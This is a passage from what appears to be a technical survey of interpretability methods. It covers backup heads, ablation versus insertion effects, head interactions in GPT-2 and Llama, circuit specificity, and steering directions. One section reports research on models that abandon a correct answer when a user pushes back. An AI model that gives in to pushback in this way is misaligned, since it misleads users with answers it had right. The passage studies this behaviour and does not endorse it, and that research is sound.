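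Compensation also comes from what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Some neurons subtract part of what an earlier head added. When researchers remove the head, these neurons subtract less, so the logit falls by less than the head's direct contribution. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for the loss of 10 per cent of one head's direct contribution in over 40 per cent of cases. Different neurons do this on different prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

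Rushing and Nanda also offer a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many layers refine a running guess at the next token, and several heads can do the same job. The first head to do it also writes a signal that the job is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it. In support, they report that GPT-2 small's backup name movers copy names on some ordinary text, and also in the name task when given the name movers' usual input. Induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair, though, which counts against the hypothesis.

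### Recovering the hidden effect

Suppose a network has a margin of +3, to which one head directly contributes 4. If researchers remove the head and later components restore 2.8, the margin falls only to +1.8. The measured effect of removal is then 1.2, less than a third of the head's direct contribution.

Two different networks could produce these numbers. In one, a backup adds nothing in the normal run and 2.8 when the head is removed, while everything else adds −1. In the other, an eraser subtracts 2.8 in response to the head and nothing when the head is removed, while everything else adds 1.8.

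| Run | Network with a backup | Network with an eraser |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +3 | +3 |
| Head removed | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Backup or eraser removed | +3 | +5.8 |
| Both removed | −1 | +1.8 |
| Head removed, backup or eraser frozen | −1 | −1 |

Freezing the later component at its normal output recovers the full drop of 4 in the margin in both networks. In the network with a backup, removing both components also recovers it, taking the margin from +3 to −1. In the network with an eraser, removing both has the same effect as removing the head alone. Removal reveals the drop of 4 there only if researchers remove the eraser first and then the head, which takes the margin from +5.8 to +1.8.

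An insertion test also distinguishes the two networks. In a run where the head and the later component are both inactive, inserting the head's normal output raises the margin by 4 in the network with a backup, but by only 1.2 in the network with an eraser, because the eraser responds to the inserted signal. The removal and insertion effects therefore differ by 2.8 in the network with a backup, as in a weaker version of the OR model, and are equal in the network with an eraser.

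Both 4 and 1.2 are valid measurements, and which one to use depends on the question. An engineer who wants to know what deleting the head will do needs the 1.2. In the network with a backup, a researcher who wants to know which components supply the answer in the normal run needs the 4. In the network with an eraser, the head and the eraser together supply only 1.2 in the normal run, so 4 overstates how much the answer depends on the head.

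Joint removal requires many tests if researchers don't know which components to remove together. The 144 heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Freezing a suspected backup needs only its saved output from a normal run, but it creates a combination of activations that may never occur naturally, such as an eraser counteracting a head that has been removed. Freezing every later component avoids having to guess which one is the backup, but it measures only the removed head's direct contribution.

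### Finding backups when the first components are known

Gong and colleagues reduce the cost of joint removal by starting from a set of components that researchers have already identified. They remove this set, S, and score every other head u by

score of u = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u alone

The effect here is how much the model's scores for possible next tokens change, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns high probability. Some comparison of this kind is unavoidable because, as Gong and colleagues prove, any score that measures each head separately in the intact model can fail to distinguish a completely silent backup from an irrelevant head. With three name movers removed from GPT-2 small, 141 candidates remain. Each needs two runs, and all share two reference runs, for a total of 284 runs per set of prompts.

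The score ranked a documented backup above another head in 94 per cent of comparisons, compared with 60 per cent for ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone and 67 per cent for the best score computed in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage to the output, the figure fell to 40 per cent, so the method depends on removing the right heads and not just on disturbing the model. Holding the normalisation factors fixed raised the original 94 per cent to 98 per cent, which rules out normalisation as the source of the signal.

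The 94 per cent partly measures agreement with the original method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by observing which heads changed after they removed the name movers. The freezing experiments are stronger evidence. With the name movers removed, freezing the eight documented backups at their normal outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the eight heads with the highest scores lowered it by 0.90. Removing the name movers and the documented backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

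With the three name movers removed and the documented backups held back, the model still favours the right name by a mean margin of about 1.7 (2.29 minus 0.57), although this average doesn't show how many individual answers changed. The name task therefore depends on more than these heads and their backups.

Gong and colleagues' results beyond this circuit are weaker. They compared their score with a direct measure of repair in twelve further tests, covering four kinds of head. The two agreed in direction in eleven tests, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.12. They also tried completing circuits of induction heads in eight other models. Adding the highest-scoring heads worked better than adding random heads in all eight, but better than adding the next induction heads in only five.

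### Whether backups switch on

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most compensation is simpler than a "backup" component that waits for a failure and then takes over. They asked four chat models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the preference for the right verdict.

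Instead of deleting these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues changed their activations in steps. They called the size of the remaining signal the dose, λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much other units contributed to the verdict. A backup that switches on should contribute a constant amount until the signal falls below some level. Within this range they instead found that the contribution of a unit r was close to a straight line:

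contribution of r = own + γλ

"Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ is the slope. If γ is negative, r contributes more as the original signal weakens. Of the 81 units that the altered neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range. In GPT-2 small, the intervention could reach ten heads in the name task. The contributions of seven of them followed a line, and all seven slopes were negative.

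Ahmad and colleagues conclude that removal releases opposition that was already present. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30 per cent, because deleting a head usually reduces the residual stream's norm, while replacing a neuron's value with its value from an opposite statement may not.

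A negative slope is still compatible with preemption, because a name mover whose output lowers a backup's contribution suppresses that backup, whether gradually or all at once. The evidence counts against a spare component that stays idle until another fails. Gong and colleagues' results also count against this, since the backups already contributed 0.57 in the normal run and contributed more with each name mover removed. But apart from the name task, Ahmad and colleagues tested only true-or-false verdicts, and they chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words related to truth. The ratio of negative to positive slopes could be very different among other units. Their intermediate doses also lay between the doses they had used for fitting, so a smooth curve might fit as well as a line.

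### Redundancy among autoencoder latents

Sparse autoencoders can introduce redundancy of their own, because they often split one feature across several latents, the entries of the learned dictionary. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google, represents who is speaking, whether that is the default assistant, an assigned persona such as a factory robot, or a character in a story. They met this problem in a preliminary check, for which they give no figures, when removing a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it.

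Removing a latent may have little effect because other latents carry the rest of the same feature, or because the model recovers the information from other tokens, where different latents represent it. Recovery from other tokens would be redundancy in the network. The split across latents is partly a product of the autoencoder, since a different one might represent the feature with a single latent. A latent can therefore be a partial cause of a behaviour even if the feature it helps to represent is necessary for it.

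Splitting a feature across latents doesn't always hide the effect of removing one. Suppose the margin is +3, including 4 from the feature. If two latents supply 2 each on every input, removing one leaves the margin at +1, and the answer doesn't change. But if each latent supplies the whole 4 on different inputs, removing one lowers the margin to −1 wherever that latent is active. Danilov and colleagues assume the second kind of splitting when they choose which latents to study. They estimate that a feature has about 2.5 latents, each active on about 40 per cent of the relevant inputs. But their explanation for the failed removals works only if the latents share the contribution on each input, as in the first case, or can replace one another.

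Because of these failures, Danilov and colleagues used steering, adding each latent's direction to the residual stream at every token position, at plus or minus twice the latent's peak activation. They generated 72 responses per latent, and another language model looked for a consistent change in behaviour. Steering can reveal what a latent promotes even if several others carry the same feature, and using both signs shows what it suppresses. For example, steering negatively with either of two latents made personas and story characters sound more like the default assistant, and steering with both at once had the strongest effect.

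Steering does not test necessity, and at these strengths it is weak evidence of sufficiency. The model does not produce twice a latent's peak activation on the inputs studied, and an autoencoder latent is never negative. Large changes can also affect behaviour whatever their direction. Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 72, 60 and 40 per cent of them passed the same test for a consistent effect. The random directions mostly produced changes that were hard to classify, and none produced the assistant-like behaviour associated with some of the real latents. This difference is better evidence for the latents' specific labels than passing the test is. The researchers warn against treating the two latents as necessary or sufficient for immersed role-play.

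Danilov and colleagues also take the failed removals to show that removal understates a latent's role. This is plausible, but it assumes that the latent had a causal role. Removing a latent that accompanies a behaviour without causing it would also have no effect, and steering with that latent at high strength could still produce something similar to the behaviour. Removing all the suspected latents together, at every token where they are active, would help decide between these explanations, but researchers would first have to find the whole group.

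### Overdetermination in language models

In 2024 Mueller noted that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although preemption was already known. He expected that causes of the same effect would usually add up, so each would make a measurable contribution. A clear demonstration would need two components that are both active in the normal run, each enough to produce the effect without the other. It would also have to show that removing one does not change the other's output, since otherwise the second might only be compensating for the removal.

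Backup name movers don't meet this last condition, because their contribution roughly triples when the name movers are removed. The OR connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small come closer to meeting it, especially where several induction heads sent interchangeable input to one later head. Any of these induction heads that are in the same layer can't compensate for each other, because heads in one layer work in parallel. But GPT-2 small isn't large by current standards, and an OR label means only that denoising found a connection that noising missed.

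Khemais's construction, in which each feature is sufficient but not necessary, needs no repair mechanism, but it isn't evidence about a trained language model. Danilov and colleagues studied a much larger model than GPT-2 small, but did not test whether the suspected latents could replace one another. The later findings therefore weaken Mueller's caveat more for GPT-2 small than for large models.

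Whether an effect is overdetermined also depends on how researchers define the effect. If it is the size of the margin, features whose contributions add up don't overdetermine it, because removing any one of them shrinks the margin. If it is the model's answer, the two-of-three model's answer is overdetermined when all three features are active, because any two are enough to produce it. Overdetermined answers may therefore be common in language models even if components that exactly duplicate each other are rare.

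## Features that matter only together or only in some contexts

A redundant feature matters less when its substitute is active. Other features matter only when something else is active too, or only on certain kinds of input. These two cases are closely related because a trained network's weights are fixed, so a prompt can change a feature's effect only through the other activations the prompt produces. If a feature matters on some prompts and not on others, its effect depends on other features, even if researchers haven't identified them.

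### What averages hide

Suppose a network has a margin of +3 on every prompt. Removing one feature lowers the margin by 5 on 40 per cent of the prompts, which takes it to −2 and changes the answer, and has no effect on the other 60 per cent. The average effect is 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the mean margin falls to +1. Removing A from the two-of-three model with all features active gives the same averages, but it lowers the margin by 2 every time and never changes the answer. The average makes the first feature look like a weak cause on every prompt, although it is necessary on some prompts and irrelevant on the rest.

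Counting changed answers separates these two cases, since accuracy falls to 60 per cent in the first and stays at 100 per cent in the second. But a third case can give the same result as the first. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the margin on every prompt, and the margin is +1 on 40 per cent of prompts and +4 on the others. Removing the feature also lowers accuracy to 60 per cent, although the feature does the same thing on every prompt. The prompts differ in how much support the answer gets from elsewhere. To tell all three cases apart, researchers have to look at the change in the margin on each prompt.

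In the first case, researchers could divide the prompts into two kinds and call the feature necessary on one of them. But they need a way to tell the two kinds apart without using the removal test. If they select the prompts on which removal changed the answer, the feature is necessary on those prompts by definition.

Effects in real networks vary a great deal between prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task on 1,000 pairs of prompts. For 22 of these heads, the standard deviation of the insertion effect was larger than its mean, but many of the means were so close to zero that even a small spread would exceed them. Their confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation of the removal effect was also larger than its mean for about 15 heads, including some with sizeable means. One name mover, for example, has a mean removal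 effect of 0.38 and a standard deviation of about 0.6, so removing it probably raises the margin on a fair number of prompts.

### Interaction between two features

The interaction between two features is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The table gives each effect as the drop in the margin from its value when every feature is active.

| Model | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
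|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 6 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Two-of-three | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

In the AND model, removing A alone causes all the damage, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. In the OR model, the damage appears only when both features are removed, so the joint effect is larger than the sum. The signs of these differences reverse if researchers insert the features instead. The signs for removal are also opposite to those in the earlier comparison of removal with insertion.

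How two features interact can depend on a third feature and on the choice of measure. In the two-of-three model, A and B do not interact if the measure is the margin, but they do if researchers record only whether the network gives the answer. Either A or B is then enough when C is active, as in the OR model, but the network needs both when C is inactive, as in the AND model. Researchers who tested the pair only with C active would conclude that A and B can replace each other, while those who tested it only with C inactive would conclude that neither works without the other.

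Larger groups have further interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of removing a group equals the sum of its members' separate effects plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more members. The 26 heads in the name circuit have about 67 million such terms. Shapley values summarise these terms as one number per head, so they don't show which heads depend on which others.

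### Interactions in the name task

The single-head results show how much of a patching score can come from interaction. Both tests in the table use the corrupted prompts with three different names. The last column is the removal effect minus the insertion effect, so a positive value means the head has more effect in the normal run.

| Head | Removal effect | Insertion effect | Interaction with the rest |
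|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover (L9H9) | +0.29 | +2.58 | −2.28 |
| Backup name mover (L10H10) | +0.11 | +0.48 | −0.37 |
| S-inhibition head (L8H6) | +1.21 | −0.02 | +1.24 |
| Induction head (L5H5) | +1.08 | +0.02 | +1.06 |
| Negative name mover (L10H7) | −1.25 | −1.61 | +0.37 |

S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and negative name movers lower the score of the right name. The name mover L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero) ranks first of all 144 heads by insertion but twelfth by removal. Another name mover ranks second by insertion but 142nd by removal, because removing it from the normal run raises the margin.

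Inserting the induction head's activation into a run on a corrupted prompt has almost no effect. The head helps to detect which name appeared twice, and the corrupted prompts contain no repeated name. They also contain neither "Mary" nor "John", so even if the inserted activation steers the name movers away from one position, they can't copy "Mary" from another. Ranking heads by the effect of inserting them would leave out nearly all the heads that detect repetition, while ranking them by the effect of removing them would undervalue the name movers and their closest backups.

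Most of the interaction disappears if the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, because both prompts then contain a repeated name. With this corruption, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 even when Vaidyanathan and colleagues rank heads by removal.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested which heads depend on each other by pairing the four S-inhibition heads with the nine heads that supply them with information about the repeated name. All 36 interactions had the sign expected under the AND model. The largest, −0.50, was between L8H6 and the induction head L5H5. Removing L5H5 lowers the margin by 1.08 in the normal run, but by only about 0.58 once L8H6 is gone. In a pure AND model, removing L5H5 after L8H6 would have no effect, so L5H5 must also work through other heads. This dependence is weaker than in the AND gates that Chen and colleagues identified, where removing a second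 connection had little further effect.

The same heads can raise or lower the margin, depending on which other heads are present. In the isolation test described earlier, removing the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the margin. When the circuit's 26 heads were already gone, removing the other 118 raised it by 1.08. Removing all 144 heads therefore left a higher margin than removing only the 26, and this was true of 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts.

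The pair tests also show that, of the four backup name movers that most resemble name movers, three have about the same removal effect whether or not the name movers are in place. Summed over all eight backups, the removal effects rise by about 1.06 when the name movers are gone, close to the increase of 1.11 in direct contributions that Gong and colleagues measured. But more than half of the 1.06 comes from one head, L11H2, which lowers the margin by 0.36 in the normal run and raises it by 0.24 without the name movers, so much of the apparent backup comes from a head that no longer lowers the margin.

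Like attention heads, MLPs can interact. On the greater-than task, removing the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the margin by 0.37, and removing the one in layer 2 lowers it by 0.52. Removing both lowers it by 1.11, which is 0.22 more than the sum of the separate effects. This positive interaction is a mild version of the OR model. The MLP in layer 0 has a negative interaction with each of the next three MLPs, as one would expect if they use its output.

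Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions instead of trying to eliminate them, because their size and sign carry information about what a head does. Interpreting interactions this way worked in GPT-2 small partly because earlier researchers had already identified groups of heads with distinct roles. An unexplained interaction in another model would be harder to interpret, since heads with different roles can have interactions of the same sign. Artificial networks are also a poor guide to how common interactions are, since 99 of the 129 small transformers that other researchers had compiled directly from programs to test interpretability methods showed none.

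### Heads that depend on other heads

A small transformer from particle physics appears to contain an attention head that is useful mainly alongside others. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) trained a network with 16 attention heads to distinguish jets (sprays of particles) produced by top quarks from background jets, which are produced by lighter quarks and gluons. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the full network reached 0.979.

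Rai and Ganguly removed all but one head and restored five others in turn. The first head alone gave an AUC of 0.868, and the next three raised it gradually to 0.909. Restoring the fifth, L1H3, raised it to 0.947, and the sixth raised it to 0.953. Rai and Ganguly conclude that L1H3 works only when the earlier heads are present. They support this with the finding that inserting L1H3's normal output into a corrupted run moved the score in the wrong direction.

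The jump in AUC from 0.909 to 0.947 does not by itself establish that L1H3 needs the other heads, because the heads were restored in only one order. L1H3 might have raised the AUC just as much if it had been restored second. Measuring an interaction takes four runs, one for each combination of L1H3 present or absent and the heads it supposedly needs present or absent, and this sequence provides only two of them.

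Removing heads in pairs shows that L1H3 depends partly on the first head. Removing L1H3 from the full network lowers the score for top-quark jets by about 1.50, but only by about 1.06 if the first head is already gone. L1H3's interactions with two of the three heads restored in between are close to zero, so there is little sign that it depends on those two.

Rai and Ganguly also mistakenly read some of the pair results as redundancy. They report that removing two heads from the same layer does less damage than the sum of the separate removals, which fits the AND model rather than two heads that can replace each other. The figures are also suspicious because, in all four same-layer pairs, removing both heads does the same damage, to within rounding, as removing just one of them. This would happen if the second removal had accidentally restored the first head.

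Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, examined how attention heads depend on each other in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and trained the gates to improve the model's predictions on a task without changing the model's weights. They then trained the gates further, once with a slight push towards 1 and once with a slight push towards 0. A head is facilitating if its gate stays high despite the push towards 0, interfering if its gate stays low despite the push towards 1, and irrelevant if its gate follows the push in both directions.

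In the toy AND model, both gates have to stay open, so both features are facilitating in every fit. In the toy OR model, the push towards 0 can close either gate but not both, so A is facilitating in some fits and irrelevant in others, depending on which gate closes first.

Nam and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds. The table gives the percentages of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model.

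| Task | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4 | 68.5 | 59.2 |
| Common sense | 18.7 | 60.3 | 22.2 |
| Mathematics | 25.3 | 75.0 | 21.2 |

On the syntax task, the last two columns add up to 127.7 per cent, so at least 27.7 per cent of the heads were facilitating at one point and interfering at another. Nam and colleagues infer that the models contain several sets of heads, each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active.

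Some of the variation may be noise in the fitting. Across the four models, about 26 per cent of heads were facilitating in an average syntax fit. If these heads had been a random selection each time, about 95 per cent of heads would have been facilitating at least once in ten fits, and practically none every time. The real figures lie between those expected from random selection and those expected from a fixed set, so heads have some stable tendencies on the syntax task, but few have a fixed role. Mathematics has a larger stable core, and a head in that core comes closer to being necessary.

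The method can also show that heads matter only for one kind of prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Nam and colleagues trained gates to disable five tasks when the prompt gave an instruction but preserve them when it gave ten worked examples. They then tested the gates on a sixth task, turning singular nouns into plurals. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 0 with an instruction, but only from 98 to 92 per cent with examples. Together, the suppressed heads were necessary for the task when the prompt gave an instruction and almost dispensable when it gave examples. The separation was less clean when they trained gates to do the reverse, as accuracy with an instruction fell to 21 per cent even though the gates were meant to preserve it.

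### Consistency and specificity

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many examples of one task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani asked whether the same parts matter from one example to the next (consistency) and whether they matter more for that task than for others (specificity). They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, the name task and school science questions.

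For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the effect of every unit and selected the top 10 per cent. The task's circuit was the set of units selected in at least half the examples. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) and once with individual MLP neurons, using two methods of estimating effects. To measure specificity, they set a circuit's activations to zero and compared the drop in accuracy on its own task with the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

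| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's selected units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 78–89% | 4–5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit | 1–5 points | 27–29 points |

Component circuits are consistent within a task but hardly specific to it. Most components that matter for one addition problem also matter for another, but removing the circuit for science questions damages addition about as much as removing the circuit for addition. The circuits overlap heavily, and in Llama-3.2-3B all six share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP layers. Zeroing an MLP layer deletes everything it does, so a layer can easily be necessary for a task without doing anything specific to that task.

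Neuron circuits are specific to their task but vary between examples. Removing the few neurons that recur across examples damages their own task far more than other tasks, so they are real causes. But about 95 per cent of the neurons selected for a given example are not among these recurring neurons. If these estimates are right, most of the neurons that matter on one prompt matter little on most others, and averaging their effects over the task would make them look like weak causes or not causes at all.

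The cut-off probably exaggerates this inconsistency. A neuron just inside the top 10 per cent on one example may fall just outside it on the next, even though its effect has hardly changed. The methods also pick out different components. Their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while one of the methods gave circuits for different tasks that overlapped by 0.56. But both methods produced the contrast between components and neurons, and so did a repeat of the experiment that used average activations instead of zero.

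In one exception, removing the neuron circuit for the name task left accuracy on that task unchanged. In another, removing the components that appeared in the circuit for addition but not in another task's circuit reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks, so those components were specific to addition. Using smaller units does not necessarily solve the problem. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

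### Two paths to one sum

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path combines approximate values and estimates the sum as about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95.

In a simplified version, the size path adds 1 to the score of every number from 88 to 97, and the digit path adds 1 to the score of every number ending in 5. The number 95 scores 2, and no other number scores more than 1. Removing either path leaves 95 tied with nine other numbers below 100. Both paths are therefore necessary for a clear answer and neither is sufficient, as in the AND model, even though their contributions to each number's score are added together.

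Measuring a single margin can hide this dependence completely. The lead of 95 over 94 comes only from the digit path, because the size path supports both numbers equally. The lead of 95 over 85 comes only from the size path. Researchers who measured only the margin over 94 would conclude that the size path has no effect. To see what each path does, they need to compare 95 with several rivals or look at the full set of scores. The real network may also contain overlapping rules like those Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B, in which case it may not need every feature on either path.

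Some features on the digit path matter only for particular sums. Lindsey and colleagues describe one that is active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. If all pairs of last digits are equally common, at most 2 per cent of sums have this combination. Even if removing the feature lowered the margin by 5 on each of those sums, the average drop over all sums would be only 0.1.

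The tracing method behind these results produced diagrams that left out the computations that determine where attention heads get their information, according to a later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic published the work. The diagrams could therefore miss a feature that interacts with an attention head by directing it to the right position, as the layer-1 head seems to do for another head in the protein model that Jedryszek and Crook studied.

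Researchers have proposed other accounts of addition for other models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotating it. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a model that represents a number by its position on several circles and adds on each circle separately. On a circle with period 5, for instance, 6 and 8 become 1 and 3, which add to 4. The answer could then be 4, 9, 14 and so on, so no single circle is enough to identify 14.

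Goodfire tested this account by steering along all the circles at once, at many times their natural strength. This is evidence that the circles together can control the answer, but it doesn't show how much the model depends on any one of them, or whether they would be sufficient at their natural strength.

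## Language-model directions tested both ways

Goodfire tested the circles in its model only by steering. Other studies have tested a single direction or a set of features by both removing and inserting it. Most of these studies examine a property of the whole response, such as whether it is in Chinese, so they count the responses that have the property instead of measuring a margin.

### Asking for clarification

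Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, often asks for details before it helps with a mildly awkward request. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave the model 100 such requests, including one to comfort a friend whose father had just died. A panel of language models labelled 42 of the responses as asking for clarification.

To find a direction for this behaviour, Jalal-Kamali recorded the residual stream at layer 40 of 80 on the last token of the prompt. The direction is the average activation on requests where the model then asked for clarification, minus the average on requests where it did not. Jalal-Kamali computed it from 50 requests, then added multiples of it at layer 40, at every token position, while the model responded to the other 50.

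| Amount added | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying responses, of 50 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 43 |

The paper's abstract describes this as driving the behaviour from 0 to 86 per cent, but the rate was 0 per cent at −12 and 40 per cent without steering. At +12, the model asked for clarification on 23 of the 30 requests it had answered directly without steering, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is about 0.77.

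That figure depends on a very large intervention. The median length of the residual stream at this layer is 12.1, so +12 adds a vector about as long as the stream itself. At +3, only five more responses contained a request for clarification. Even +3 may be more than the model produces by itself. Checking this would require the distance between the two averages that define the direction, which Jalal-Kamali does not report.

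For the removal test, Jalal-Kamali subtracted the residual stream's component along the direction at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise write it back. A second run swapped the two halves of the data.

| Clarifying responses, of 50 | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 21 | 23 |
| Direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

Removal stopped 14 of the 21 cases in the first split and 18 of the 23 in the second, so the probability of necessity (PN) is about 0.73 over both splits. Two other responses in the first split began to ask for clarification.

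The random direction is a weaker control than it appears, because removing it changes the residual stream very little. The stream has 8,192 dimensions, so a random direction typically carries only about 1 per cent of its length. Removing the random direction left 14 of the 100 responses identical, whereas removing the fitted direction changed every response. A stricter control would subtract a vector in a random direction that is as long as the component removed along the fitted direction. Jalal-Kamali reports no random control for the steering test.

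The surviving cases may reflect redundancy in the model or an imprecise estimate of the direction. The directions from the two halves have a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 would mean they were identical. If both are independent estimates of one true direction, removing either would leave about 18 per cent of the signal along the true direction (1 − 0.82).

The direction may also partly represent how vague a request is, rather than a decision to ask about it. Jalal-Kamali trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on activations, to predict which requests would lead the 70B model to ask for clarification. Its accuracy was 0.87 on the 70B model's activations, where guessing gives 0.5. A similar probe reached 0.72 on the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model that had not written any of the responses.

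Jalal-Kamali calls the direction sufficient and says it accounts for most of the behaviour. The removal results fit the second claim. But the direction is not strictly necessary, and the steering results don't establish that it is sufficient at a normal strength. The direction therefore looks like a strong partial cause.

### Giving in to pushback

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when a user objects, for instance by asking "Are you certain about that?" They tested eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on trivia questions. For each model, they compared activations when it switched to a wrong answer with activations when it kept the right answer to the same question.

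Aamir and Bin Adil considered a direction usable if it separated the two outcomes on held-out questions with an AUC of at least 0.70. Only the 7B and 14B Qwen models and the 8B Llama model had such a direction. The researchers then removed the direction at every layer in two of these models and in one model whose direction had failed the test.

| Model | AUC | Switches to a wrong answer | Change after removal, in points (95% interval) |
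|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction prevented about 27 per cent of the switches, so it contributes to the behaviour but is far from necessary. Aamir and Bin Adil say they have not located the mechanism.

They conclude that a direction's AUC predicts whether removing it will matter. The evidence for this is weak, because only one of the three models showed an effect, and the models also differ in size or family. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a fall of 4.8 points, so its direction may matter as much as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result excludes an effect of that size, but 13 per cent of the Llama responses degenerated into repetition, whether or not the direction was removed.

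The control is the failed direction instead of a random one. It belongs to a different model, so we can't tell from it whether removing some other direction from Qwen2.5-7B would have had the same effect. The 4.8-point effect is also small compared with other sources of variation. When Aamir and Bin Adil ran a model at lower numerical precision, the labels changed on 10 to 12 per cent of responses, so they used full precision for all their results.

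They did not try adding the direction. They suggest that if removing it makes a model give in less often, adding it should make the model give in more often, and that it would be informative if adding it did not. That result would not undermine the removal result, because the two tests also give different results in the AND model.

Another direction had a stronger effect in Qwen models than in a Llama model. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes a direction for whether a user wants criticism or just recognition. On prompts that explicitly asked for blunt feedback, steering towards recognition reduced the rate of feedback from 0.77 to 0.07 and from 0.80 to 0.12 in two Qwen models, but only from 0.68 to 0.42 in Llama-8B. A direction for the same property can therefore be nearly decisive in some models and only a partial cause in another.

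### Choosing a language

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, tested directions that separate English from Chinese, and English from Spanish, in Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. At each layer, Srivastav used principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations varied most, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. The interventions were

insertion: h′ = h + αΔd

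removal: h′ = h − [(h − μ)·d]d

where h is the activation, d is the direction with length 1, and μ is the average activation over both languages. Δ is the average distance along d between the two languages, so α expresses the strength of the steering in units of a natural difference. On average, English lies at −Δ/2 from the midpoint and Chinese at +Δ/2. Removal moves an activation to the midpoint, not to zero.

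The table gives the main Chinese results for Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers. The third column shows where the edit puts an average activation, measured from the midpoint.

| Layer | Edit | New position | Chinese characters in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | English prompts, steered to Chinese, α = 3 | +2.5Δ | 0 → 95% |
| 18 | Chinese prompts, steered to English, α = 2 | −1.5Δ | 89 → 0.3% |
| 24 | English prompts, steered to Chinese, α = 0.5 | 0 | 0 → 98% |
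| 24 | Chinese prompts, direction removed | 0 | 89 → 18% |

The effect of steering is specific to the direction. At layer 18 with α = 5, steering along the direction made 99 per cent of the output Chinese, compared with 3 per cent for a random vector of the same length. In Llama-3.2-1B, random vectors caused some drift between languages in the later layers. Srivastav does not report a control in which a random direction is removed.

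At layers 17 and 18, steering worked at strengths well outside the normal range. With α = 3, steering moves an average English activation five times as far from the midpoint as an average Chinese activation is. Removing the direction had no effect in Qwen's early and middle layers, but this is weak evidence that the model doesn't need it there, because Srivastav removed it at one layer at a time and later layers could restore it. Jalal-Kamali prevented this by removing the direction everywhere.

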